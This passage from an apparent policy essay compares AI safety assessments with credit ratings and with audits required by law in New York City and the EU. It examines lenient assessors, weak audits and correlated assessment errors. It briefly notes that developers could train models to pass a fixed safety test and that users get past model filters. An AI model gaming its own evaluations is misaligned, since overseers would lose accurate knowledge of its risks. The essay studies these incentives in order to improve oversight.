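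After 1975 the NRSRO label spread into rules on pensions, housing, insurance and banking. State insurance regulators, for example, sorted bonds into six classes that followed the ratings. In the 1990s an insurer had to hold capital equal to 0.3% of the value of a bond rated A− or higher, 4.5% for a bond rated B and 30% for a bond in default.

Another rule governed money-market funds, which hold short-term debt and are treated by savers almost like bank accounts. After several companies defaulted on commercial paper, a form of short-term borrowing, despite good ratings, the SEC tightened its Rule 2a-7 in 1991 by giving ratings more weight. A fund could hold no more than 5% of its assets in paper with the second-best grade, and no more than 1% in such paper from any one company.

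The Basel II agreement of 2004 extended the practice to bank regulation around the world. Banks normally had to hold capital equal to 8% of their assets, after multiplying each asset by a risk weight. Under the agreement's standard method, a loan to a company rated AAA had a weight of 20%, and a loan to an unrated company 100%. A bank lending $100 million therefore needed $1.6 million of capital if the borrower was rated AAA and $8 million if it was unrated. American regulators had already applied this idea in 2001 to securitisations, which are bonds made from pools of loans. A bank that held $100 million of ordinary home mortgages needed $4 million of capital. If it exchanged them for AAA securities made from similar mortgages, it needed $1.6 million.

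### The incentive in numbers

*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Harris, Opp and Opp, 2010; final journal version 2013) turned the argument into a mathematical model. The agency in the model decides how much to spend on learning about borrowers and which of them to rate highly. Investors understand its incentives perfectly, so they are never fooled. They pay more for a highly rated bond because the rating may contain information about the borrower and because regulation makes the bond cheaper to hold.

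In this model, a regulatory benefit always increases the number of high ratings, but it can make ratings more or less accurate. A small benefit can improve accuracy if better information would help the agency find more sound borrowers to charge for a high rating. Once the benefit passes a certain size, the agency earns most by collecting no information and rating every borrower highly. Investors still pay for these ratings, even though they know the ratings are uninformative.

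Something like this may have happened in the insurance market. Thomas McGuire, then an executive at Moody's, described it in a 1995 speech that Partnoy quotes. An agency gives a risky bond a generous rating. The agency and the investment bank collect their fees, the issuer sells its debt, and the insurer can own a high-yielding bond without holding much capital against it. McGuire said "there is no one to be misled", because the insurer knows what it is buying.

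An example shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose 100 companies apply to an assessor and 60 of them are safe. A certificate sells for 5, and a real test costs 2 per applicant. A rigorous assessor tests all 100 and certifies the 60, earning 60 × 5 − 100 × 2 = 100. A lenient assessor certifies all 100 without testing any. If the only buyers are people who want information and know how the assessor works, its certificates are worthless and it earns nothing. If the law rewards any certificate, the lenient assessor earns 100 × 5 = 500.

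In practice, a certificate may be valuable for both reasons. The last two rows of the table assume that informed buyers pay 5 for a genuine certificate and that the law adds a reward of 2 or 3 to any certificate.

| Value of a certificate | Rigorous assessor earns | Lenient assessor earns |
|---|---|---|
| 5 from informed buyers, nothing from the law | 100 | 0 |
| Nothing from informed buyers, 5 from the law | 100 | 500 |
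| 5 from informed buyers, 2 from the law | 220 | 200 |
| 5 from informed buyers, 3 from the law | 280 | 300 |

The balance tips when the legal reward reaches 2.5, half of what buyers will pay for real information. In general, let *s* be the share of applicants who are safe, *v* what buyers pay for information, *r* the legal reward and *c* the cost of a test. Per applicant, the rigorous assessor earns *s*(*v* + *r*) − *c* and the lenient one earns *r*. Leniency pays better when

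*r*(1 − *s*) > *sv* − *c*.

The left side is the legal reward collected from applicants who should have failed, and the right side is the profit from selling honest information. Expensive tests make the problem worse because they reduce that profit. If a test costs 2.5 instead of 2, a legal reward of only 1.25 is enough to make leniency more profitable than honesty. A high share of safe applicants lessens the problem, because the lenient assessor then gains few extra customers.

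The example leaves out the risk that a lenient assessor will lose its approval or face lawsuits if a system it certified does serious harm. In the second row of the table, leniency brings in 400 more than honest work. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, honesty is more profitable only if the assessor expects exposure to cost it more than 4,000, which is forty times its profit from an honest round of testing. Few small firms have that much to lose. The example also leaves out professional pride, which surely has some effect.

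### Evidence from the bond market

The claim that legal recognition makes a rating more valuable needs to be tested separately from the claim that it makes ratings worse. The evidence for the first claim is better.

The cleanest test comes from Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS), a Canadian agency that the SEC recognised in February 2003. DBRS was already rating companies, so recognition changed the legal standing of its ratings without telling investors anything new about the bonds. *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Kisgen and Strahan, 2010) compared each company's DBRS rating with its ratings from already recognised agencies and tracked its bond yields. After recognition, yields moved in the direction implied by the DBRS rating. A DBRS rating one notch higher went with borrowing costs 0.39 percentage points lower, or $3.9 million a year on $1 billion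 of debt.

Most of this effect came from companies that DBRS had rated more favourably than its competitors had. A regulatory licence should produce this pattern, because a second favourable rating can help a bond qualify under a rule, while a second unfavourable one usually changes nothing. If the effect had come from investors trusting DBRS's judgement more after recognition, its unfavourable ratings should have moved yields about as much as its favourable ones.

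Partnoy's evidence from the change to Rule 2a-7 is less clear. Leland Crabbe and Mitchell Post, economists at the Federal Reserve, found that money-market funds cut their holdings of second-grade commercial paper from 8.22% of assets in late 1989 to 0.01% in December 1991. Between June 1990 and February 1991, the gap in yield between second-grade and top-grade paper widened from 21 to 47 basis points. But holdings had already fallen to 4.24% in the first half of 1990, before the SEC proposed the change in July, and they ended up far below the 5% that the new rule still allowed. The defaults of 1989 and 1990 and a recession had probably frightened the funds too. Crabbe and Post acknowledged some of these influences but still concluded that the rule had significantly reduced lending to medium-grade companies.

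Behr and colleagues tested the claim about quality by comparing bonds that Moody's had rated by May 1975, just before the net capital rule, with bonds it rated between July 1975 and December 1978. They counted defaults in both groups through the end of 1987. If standards had stayed the same, Baa bonds (Moody's equivalent of BBB) from the later group should have been no more likely to default than those from the earlier group.

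About 2.2% of the earlier bonds defaulted, and the rate for the later bonds was 4.3 percentage points higher. The difference is smaller among bonds with the same rating, but remains statistically significant. According to the published version, *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* (2018), companies that Moody's first rated Baa after the rule were 19% more likely to fall below investment grade later. A generous rating is worth most at Baa, because many of the rules set their cutoff just below it.

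This is good evidence of inflation, but it does not establish the cause. The rule affected all of Moody's ratings at once, so there are no unaffected Moody's bonds to compare. However, Behr and colleagues repeated their test with false dates for the rule and found no similar effect, which makes a general downward trend in quality less likely.

They also found that Moody's still distinguished strong borrowers from weak ones, though it had become more generous. Among the later bonds, a Baa was 3.6 times as likely to default as an A, compared with 3.0 times among the earlier ones. This finding counts against Partnoy's stronger claim that approved agencies "no longer need to generate valuable information". Behr and colleagues say that their own hypothesis "is not so bold".

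### Other explanations for poor ratings

Some scholars think that concern for reputation kept the agencies' ratings reliable. *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (Partnoy, 2017) reports that Claire Hill argued in 2004 that the agencies were good at providing information and that the regulatory-licence view was mistaken. The preserved order of the ratings partly supports Hill. So does Behr and colleagues' finding that defaults rose more among small companies, whose failures attract less attention and do less damage to an agency's reputation. Reputation seems to have limited the inflation without preventing it. It probably limits inflation less for a new kind of product, because the agency has no record yet to be judged on.

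Another explanation is that the wrong party paid for the ratings. When a bond's issuer pays for its rating, the agency has a reason to please the issuer, whatever the rules are. Behr and colleagues cite research showing that S&P's ratings rose to the level of Moody's after S&P began charging issuers in 1974. They also cite Egan-Jones, which charged investors and whose ratings did not get worse when it became an NRSRO. The Egan-Jones case counts against the view that legal recognition is harmful on its own. But it fits the simple example above fairly well, because an agency that depends on subscribers still has to sell them information.

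The switch from charging investors to charging issuers also makes the study of the 1975 rule harder to interpret. Behr and colleagues used Moody's because it had begun charging issuers in 1970, well before the rule, and they separately examined the year between S&P's switch and the SEC's action. But the earlier group could include bonds that Moody's first rated before 1970, when investors still paid.

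Payment by issuers also allows rating shopping, in which an issuer approaches several agencies and hires the one with the best opinion. This inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency is equally likely to rate a bond one notch too high, correctly, or one notch too low, and that their errors are independent. An issuer that consults three agencies and publishes the best result will get a rating that is too high about 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³). *Ratings Reform* (Coffee, 2011) cites work by Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz criticising this practice in the market for complex securitisations.

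Those securities were also hard to rate. Coffee cites Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford, who showed that small errors about the loans in a pool can become large errors about the bonds built on it. An agency could therefore have made the large mistakes of the mid-2000s in good faith. Difficulty also encourages issuers to shop for ratings, because honest agencies disagree more on hard questions, and wider disagreement makes the most favourable rating more misleading.

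These explanations are compatible with Partnoy's. Investors who knew that an issuer had picked its agency could discount the rating, but the capital rules counted it in full. The rules made a flattering rating worth more, while complexity and payment by issuers made one easier to get. The record up to 2008 doesn't show how much each contributed, but it suggests that changing only the legal status of ratings would have left much of the problem in place.

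### How well the argument fits AI

Few AI laws in December 2026 offer the kind of reward the argument requires. Neither Illinois's SB 315 nor the enacted version of SB 813 does, though the original version of SB 813 did. In *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* (The Dispatch, 2025), the policy researcher Anton Leicht compared the original bill's private assessors to rating agencies and added that scrutiny of those agencies had come too late to prevent the 2008 crisis.

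Full protection from lawsuits could easily be worth more to a developer than the cost of the assessment that earns it. If a developer faces a 1% chance each year of a $10 billion judgment, protection is worth about $100 million a year (0.01 × $10 billion). METR's study of Anthropic's research was done by a very small team and must have cost a tiny fraction of that.

Leicht doubts that developers would value the protection so highly. People who expect their next model to transform history and make them enormously rich may not worry much about a lawsuit several years later. Leicht offers this as a reason not to rely on liability to keep developers careful. This doubt also weakens Partnoy's argument, because a developer that does not care about the licence has no reason to look for a lenient assessor. I expect shareholders and insurers to care even if the founders do not.

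If a future law did offer a large reward, assessors would be harder to discipline than rating agencies, at least for the most serious risks. Borrowers default often enough that default rates can be compared with ratings, but AI catastrophes are rare, and a careless assessor could go years without one. If it cleared twenty models, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that none did. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026), which applies the theory of financial auditors and rating agencies to AI, notes more generally that reputation cannot restrain an assessor whose failures nobody can reliably observe.

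Everyday failures are easier to notice. If an assessor approves a model's filters and hobbyists get past them within a week, the failure will become widely known. A law that rewards tests of protection against common misuse would therefore be less likely to keep bad assessors in business than one that rewards a finding that catastrophic risk is low.

The people at risk also differ. An investor who distrusted a rating could demand a higher yield or buy another bond. The patients of a hospital shut down by an AI-assisted attack never chose to rely on the model or its assessor, and they aren't customers who could go elsewhere. This makes leniency safer for the assessor, which again strengthens Partnoy's argument.

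However, it also gives supporters of private verification a good reply. Credit-rating rules distorted a business that already sold information to people who wanted it for their own protection. There may be little private demand for thorough tests of dangers that fall mainly on strangers, so the alternative to a mediocre assessment required by law could be no assessment at all. But weak private demand also makes leniency more tempting. If informed buyers in the example paid only 3 for a certificate, honest testing would lose money (60 × 3 − 100 × 2 = −20), and any legal reward would favour the assessor that tests nobody. The law would then have to create an incentive for good work as well as demand for assessments.

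Laws that reward a simple pass are more exposed to this problem than laws that require a detailed published report. Inflated credit ratings remained useful because there were many grades, and investors could still tell an A from a Baa. But a pass-fail certificate carries no information if every developer obtains it.

With so few frontier developers, an assessor may depend heavily on each client. Langenbucher warns that a single client's fees can come to matter more to an assessor than its reputation with everybody else. Moody's could offend almost any one company without losing much business, but an assessor with five possible clients would risk a fifth of its market. For now, some of the leading assessors avoid this pressure by taking no fees from developers, so the profit calculation in the example does not describe them well. It may describe commercial assessors better, and reforms to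 how developers choose and pay assessors could change that calculation.

On the other hand, all the frontier developers are famous, so if an assessor wrongly cleared one of their models, people would probably notice after a disaster. The bond evidence suggests that such visibility helps, since rating inflation was generally worse among small companies. But visibility didn't prevent it completely. Behr and colleagues also found that large companies with investment-grade ratings were more likely to lose them if Moody's had rated them after 1975, perhaps because agencies had inflated those ratings to keep their biggest customers.

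Partnoy wanted regulators to replace ratings with credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand for holding a risky bond. AI has no equivalent, because no market prices the chance that a model helps somebody build a weapon. But financial regulators turned to ratings largely because there were far too many bonds for them to examine, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models. A government with enough skilled staff could examine all of them itself.

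## What algorithm audits required by law have produced

Algorithm audits are a closer comparison for AI safety assessments than bond ratings are. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to have outsiders audit their hiring software for bias, and the European Union has required the largest online platforms to be audited every year. Under both laws the audited company picks the auditor, and under the EU law it always pays for the audit. Neither law rewards a good result, so the regulatory licence that Partnoy described hardly arises, but the audits have disappointed for other reasons.

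### New York's bias audits

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or screens applicants for a job or a promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit results and tell applicants about the tool. Under the law and the rules the city issued later, the audit is based mainly on one number, the impact ratio.

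The auditor calculates the impact ratio by dividing the share of each group that the tool advances by the share for the group with the highest share. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply, and the tool advances 120 of the men and 60 of the women. The rates are 30% and 20%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.67 (0.20 ÷ 0.30). If the tool scores people instead of accepting or rejecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

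Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio and does not require an employer to fix or stop using a tool with a low one. A ratio of 0.67 would still raise questions, because American discrimination law has long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

The ratio is also a poor measure of how well the tool works, since software that picked applicants at random would score close to 1. The calculation leaves out age and disability. The rules also let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a serious problem. If the tool advances 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women at one company, and the reverse at another, the ratio for women at the first company is 0.5. In the combined data, 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women advance, so the ratio is 1.

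The rules also give auditors plenty of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they may omit some historical data, such as particular periods, as long as they disclose it. They can also decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for the audit firm Eticas, call the required tests a minimum and list the metrics and the reliability of the data among the problems they met.

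Most employers seem not to have published an audit at all. About two months after New York City's audit law took effect, Fleischer-Black could find published results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers, looking for the documents as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a hiring tool.

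The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules define those words narrowly, so a tool is generally exempt unless its output outweighs every other factor. Each employer decides for itself whether its software qualifies. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer needs none or is ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They also found that nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but employers with worse ratios may also have concluded that the law did not apply to them.

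In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The responsible city department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its checks.

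The department had particular trouble with employers that disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's summary, which 100percentbronx (2025) reposted. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected them has no reason to complain, so complaints will tend to miss the employers that disclose the least. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement should increase the number of audits but not make them more informative.

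### Europe's platform audits

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Auditors check dozens of duties, ranging from simple ones, such as giving users a way to make contact, to very broad ones, such as reducing "systemic risks" to children, public health or civic debate.

The auditor rates compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative makes the overall opinion negative. According to the legal text quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), the auditor must recommend specific fixes unless the opinion is positive. The platform then has a month to adopt a plan to make them or justify its refusal.

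*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) highlights that the audit must reach "a reasonable level of assurance", which accountants use to mean high but not absolute confidence. This standard lets an auditor state that a company complied, rather than only that the audit found nothing suspicious. The accounting firm EY turned it into numerical thresholds in its audit of the Google Play app store (Google, 2025). Google would typically fail a duty if its controls had worked for less than 95% of the year, or if more than 5% of cases contained errors. These thresholds are sensible for counting late replies but much less useful for deciding whether a platform has done enough to protect children.

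The companies also help to set the criteria they are audited against. According to EY's report, Google is responsible for interpreting the law and developing the benchmarks. For example, the Act requires that users can contact a platform "rapidly". Under Google's benchmark, contact is rapid if the steps do not hinder the user from submitting a message, however long Google takes to answer. Illinois's SB 315 has a similar weakness, since its auditors will check AI developers against safety frameworks that the developers wrote.

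Benchmarks also vary between audits. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on their duty to let users label paid promotion. All eight passed, although their auditors seemed to interpret the duty differently and tested it with different rigour.

#### What the auditors concluded

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the results of the first two rounds of audits. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it is not a neutral judge of how well the system works, but its counts are useful.

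In the first round of audits, published in late 2024, 16 of the 19 services received a negative overall opinion. In the second round, 19 of 23 did. Of the other four, the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. Two more companies, Temu and XNXX, had not published a report by December 2025.

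These results look worse than they are, because one failed duty is enough for a negative overall opinion. Among opinions on individual duties, the positive share rose from 72% to 79% between the rounds, and the negative share fell from 11% to 6%.

Auditors gave positive opinions most often on duties that were easy to check. In the second round, 87% of opinions were positive on whether platforms had kept the documents behind their risk assessments. Only 32% were positive on whether platforms had identified their risks properly, and 30% on whether they had taken adequate measures against them. Most of the rest were positive with comments, and the auditor reached no conclusion in about one case in six.

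Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors had mostly examined procedure. They checked that a platform had documented a process and linked each risk to some countermeasure. Three auditors recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but didn't say whether any feature launched that year should have had one. In its report on Google Play, EY disclaims any assurance on the design or operation of the store's algorithms, so readers can learn very little from it about whether those algorithms are safe.

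#### Where they declined to judge

Many of the missing opinions concern matters that the European Commission was already investigating. An industry group advised auditors to withhold judgement in many such cases. Its members include BDO as well as EY, Deloitte and KPMG, which carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. In the first round, auditors gave no opinion on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram or TikTok.

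The stated reason is that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them, and notes that another scholar, Daniel Holznagel, doubts that the law permits these refusals. The refusals leave the public without an independent opinion during investigations that can take years, though the Commission arguably needs an auditor least where it is gathering evidence itself.

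FTI Consulting ignored the advice when it audited X, formerly Twitter, in 2024, and gave negative opinions on two systemic-risk duties that the Commission was investigating. Among other things, X had said it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but could not produce it. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission might interpret the law differently, and hired BDO for the next audit.

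BDO's report, published by X (2025), gives no opinion on ten provisions under investigation, including the two on which FTI had given negative opinions. The overall opinion is "negative" only because of these missing opinions, and BDO writes that it would otherwise have been "positive with comments". Similar gaps left Facebook and Instagram with no overall opinion. A reader who saw only "negative" could not tell whether a platform had failed a duty or its auditor had not tested one.

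X may have had other reasons to change auditors, and some EU audit rules require companies to rotate them. But the change left X with no opinion in place of a critical one, and nothing in the Act prevented this.

#### Who may rely on the reports

BDO's report is for X, the Commission and the national regulator, and BDO warns everyone else not to use it. As far as the law allows, BDO accepts responsibility only to X, and so disclaims any duty even to the Commission. EY restricts the Google Play report in much the same way and specifically excludes "users of the service". The Act obliges platforms to publish these reports, so the people it is supposed to protect can read them, but the auditors have tried to avoid being liable to those people for what they wrote.

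The audits have had some effect. Meta (2024) reported that it had already fixed two faults: information was missing about why it had removed certain advertisements, and Facebook Dating users could not switch off recommendations based on their activity. It was working on three more findings, all about its transparency reports. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, reports that regulators have also read the documents closely for recurring risks.

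The audits are harder to connect to enforcement. KPMG traces the Commission's first 15 investigations to the Commission's own requests for information. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, after an investigation that began in 2023, before any audit existed.

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) covers the third round as of 1 December, when reports were still coming out. Pornhub had again refused to verify all visitors' ages, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, but the company has not changed its policy.

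### Whether tougher consequences would help

Required audits have failed in three ways under these laws. Most New York employers that Wright and colleagues checked had published no audit. Many completed audits measured something narrow, such as an impact ratio or the existence of a policy. X and Pornhub changed little after an auditor found serious faults. Legislators could attach stronger legal consequences to audits, but that would help with some of these failures and worsen others.

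A penalty for having no audit can lead to more audits, provided that someone checks for violations. New York's fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. The fines could add up, but they will have little effect if the city misses most violations.

A penalty for bad audit results would probably make missing audits more common in New York. An employer with a low impact ratio already has good reason to decide that the law does not cover its tool, because publishing the ratio gives evidence to a rejected applicant's lawyer, and a penalty would strengthen that reason. AI developers in Illinois have less room to decide that the law does not cover them, because the state defines the largest developers partly by revenue.

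Narrow measurement becomes a bigger problem when more depends on the result. If New York made 0.8 a pass mark, the tool in the example above, with its ratio of 0.67, could pass by advancing twelve more women chosen at random (72 ÷ 300 = 24%, and 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.8), without getting any better at assessing applicants. Similarly, a developer that had to pass a fixed safety test before releasing an AI model would be tempted to train the model for the test. Auditors may also become more cautious. If Albert is right about why European auditors withhold opinions, a greater risk of liability would push them further towards questions they can answer by counting documents.

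The strongest argument for giving audits greater consequences is that platforms have ignored some of them. Article 37 lets a platform reject a recommendation if it gives reasons, and X's reasons were weak. Requiring an official to rule on those reasons by a deadline could make such refusals riskier for platforms. But the more a negative opinion harms a company, the more the company gains by replacing the auditor who gave it, so this remedy would work badly if companies remained free to switch auditors. European auditors may also be frank partly because negative opinions do their clients little harm. If one could force a platform out of Europe, firms that depend on platforms for fees would surely issue fewer negative opinions.

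Defenders of these laws can fairly reply that both are young and their standards are still forming. The European record partly supports this. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, which KPMG expected to become the main benchmark for that duty. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies were comparing their practices with the guidelines by the third round. Negative opinions on the transparency of recommendation algorithms fell from between 13% and 25% in the first round to none in the second. But some of the general improvement may not reflect better compliance, since X's record improved after it changed auditors.

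The reply that audits need time for standards to develop is weaker for New York City, where the law already had a clear measure, the impact ratio. Employers decided for themselves whether the law applied to them and the city seldom checked, which time alone will not change.

Europe's auditors will soon have to examine an AI system directly. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* reports that OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the additional duties. The first yearly audit should follow in 2027. Unless the Commission writes benchmarks for chatbot risks before then, OpenAI will probably propose its own, as Google did.

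## When many decisions rest on the same few assessments

Three accounting firms carried out nearly all of the first platform audits under Europe's Digital Services Act. If all three overlook the same kind of danger, almost every large platform will have an audit that missed it. Frontier AI has a similar overlap, since METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

In an assessment monoculture, many decisions rest on the same few assessors or methods, so one error affects them all. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a disease that kills one plant can wipe out a whole field of genetically identical ones. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled the problem mathematically for algorithms in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Two employers rank the same applicants and take turns to hire. An algorithm may rank people more accurately than either employer's staff,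 so each employer gains by adopting it. But if both adopt it, they can end up with worse hires overall, because the second employer no longer judges the remaining applicants independently.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues extended the idea in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) to systems that share only a component. They proposed that decision-makers who use the same training data or underlying model will tend to fail the same people. Their experiments supported this clearly for shared data and less clearly for shared models.

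### What counts as a monoculture

A market can be concentrated without being a monoculture, since a single large assessor might put two teams with different methods on every model. A market with dozens of firms can still be a monoculture if they all run the same test. New York's bias auditors come close to this because the city's rules require them all to calculate an impact ratio, so an employer that changes auditors will seldom learn anything of a different kind.

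Assessors can follow a common standard and still use different methods, unless the standard also prescribes the test. For example, two certifiers could check a company against ISO/IEC 42001 in different ways.

Herding means that assessors copy each other's conclusions. An assessor with doubts about a model may drop them on hearing that a respected rival has passed it. This can happen even if the two used quite different methods, and the benefit of using different methods is then lost.

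In all these cases the danger is a shared error, in which several assessments are wrong in the same way. Damage can also occur when many parties react at once to a single assessment, even a correct one. Variety among assessors helps against shared errors but does little about simultaneous reactions, which depend on how many rules and contracts refer to the same result.

### The value of a second assessor

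Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and each of two assessors has a 10% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, both will miss it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If they tend to make the same mistakes, the figure is higher. Let *p* be the chance that one assessor misses the flaw, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The chance that both miss it is

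*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the chance that both assessors would be wrong if their errors were independent. The second is the covariance of their errors, the extra chance that both are wrong.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Both miss the flaw | Second misses it, if the first did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

The last column shows why a second assessor who runs the first one's tests adds little. A second opinion is needed only when the first assessor has missed something, and the same tests will probably miss it again. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of errors in AI forecasting, describes the extreme case, in which institutions that all use one model make perfectly correlated errors and lose the benefit of having several decision-makers. Repeating a test is still a good way to catch carelessness or dishonesty. If the first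 assessor used a wrong setting or gave in to pressure from the developer, a second run would probably reveal it.

Adding more assessors doesn't solve the problem. Suppose every assessor shares a blind spot that hides 5% of dangerous flaws, and each independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each then misses 10% overall, as before. Two assessors together miss 5.3% of flaws, and five miss just over 5%. If their errors were fully independent, all five would miss the same flaw only once in 100,000 cases.

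However, a high correlation does not prove that assessors share methods. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measurement of excess agreement depends on what the researcher assumes independence would look like, and on which models and test items are counted. Difficulty alone can make errors coincide. Suppose nine flaws in ten are easy, so that an assessor misses them 1% of the time, and the tenth is so hard that an assessor misses it 91% of the time. Each assessor misses 10% of flaws on average, but two assessors with nothing in common would both miss the same 8.3% of flaws, a correlation of about 0.8. Hiring a different firm would hardly help with the hard flaws, because nobody yet knows how to find them reliably.

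Using one method to assess several models can also make it more likely that all of them pass wrongly, but less likely that any of them does. Suppose five developers each have a dangerously flawed model, and any assessor has a 10% chance of missing the flaw. If all five models go through the same test, and it catches either every flaw or none, there is a 10% chance that all five pass and a 90% chance that none do. With a separate, independent assessor for each developer, the chance that all five pass falls to one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one passes rises to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). The expected number of missed flaws is 0.5 in both cases.

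Whether relying on one shared test is riskier than using several independent assessors therefore depends on the danger. If a single model could help someone start a pandemic, having five independent assessors examine one model each would be riskier than using one shared test of equal quality for all five. The shared test is riskier if the danger is that every AI system a hospital could switch to fails at once. Variety is most clearly useful when several assessors examine the same model, but this is also the most expensive approach.

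### The mortgage ratings

S&P, Moody's and Fitch provided 98.8% of all ratings from SEC-recognised agencies at the end of 2007, according to Carrier Management (2013). They still had 94.15% of outstanding ratings at the end of 2023, according to an SEC staff report (2025). By then there were ten recognised agencies, but the Congressional Research Service (2024) puts the big three's share of revenue at 91%. The FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024* shows similar concentration in Britain, where the three largest agencies took about 92% of turnover.

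The overall American figure mostly reflects government bonds, which account for about three-quarters of the ratings. The big three's share of asset-backed securities, which include bonds backed by mortgages, had fallen to 67% because DBRS and Kroll had won much of the business. These counts can make small agencies look more important than they are. Open Banker, a financial newsletter, points out that an agency that rates every bond of one company counts as much as one that rates the same number of bonds across many companies.

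Because there were so few agencies, few other opinions were available when the mortgage ratings were wrong, though the small number of agencies did not cause the errors. To rate a mortgage bond, an agency has to estimate how many borrowers will default and how likely they are to default together. The formula for two assessors applies here too. Suppose a bond pays out unless both of two mortgages default, each with a 10% chance of doing so. It fails 1% of the time if the defaults are independent and 5.5% of the time if their correlation is 0.5. Real pools held thousands of loans, but their top-rated bonds depended on the same assumption, that most borrowers would not default at the same time. A nationwide fall in house prices would make that assumption false, and the agencies had built their models on data from decades without one.

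The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress, reported in 2011 that Moody's had no model specifically for subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) until late 2006. By then it had already rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

Investors seem to have gained little from a second opinion on collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are bonds built from pools of other debts, often mortgage bonds. A 2013 study by John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Yongjun Tang found that investors paid extra for CDOs with the top grade from both Moody's and S&P, but these defaulted more often than CDOs with the top grade from only one of them. Each agency also tended to adjust its ratings upwards when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. That looks like herding for commercial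 reasons, on top of any error the models had in common. Banks may have sought two ratings for their riskier deals, so the comparison does not measure ρ, but the higher default rate is hard to reconcile with the two ratings being independent checks.

The 83% figure counts downgrades, which can happen without any loss to holders. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig found in 2018 that triple-A mortgage bonds issued up to 2008 had lost an average of 2.3% by the end of 2013. That is poor for bonds that were supposed to be almost free of risk, but far less than if most of them had failed. CDOs did far worse. Even so, some of the damage in 2008 must have come from holders reacting to falling prices and grades, not only from borrowers missing payments.

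### Cliff effects

A cliff effect is a sudden, simultaneous reaction by many parties when a result crosses a threshold written into rules or contracts. The best-known case involves the insurance company AIG, which had sold credit default swaps, contracts that promised to cover banks' losses on CDOs. Under many of these contracts, AIG had to hand over collateral (cash or securities held as a guarantee) if the CDOs lost value or AIG's own credit rating fell.

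All three large credit rating agencies downgraded AIG on 15 September 2008. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, this set off about $13 billion of additional collateral calls. AIG could not raise the money, and the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it $85 billion.

The rating agencies were right that AIG was in trouble, and if anything they were late. The downgrades did harm because so many contracts referred to AIG's ratings. Those contracts were private, so repealing every statute that mentioned ratings would not have prevented the collateral calls.

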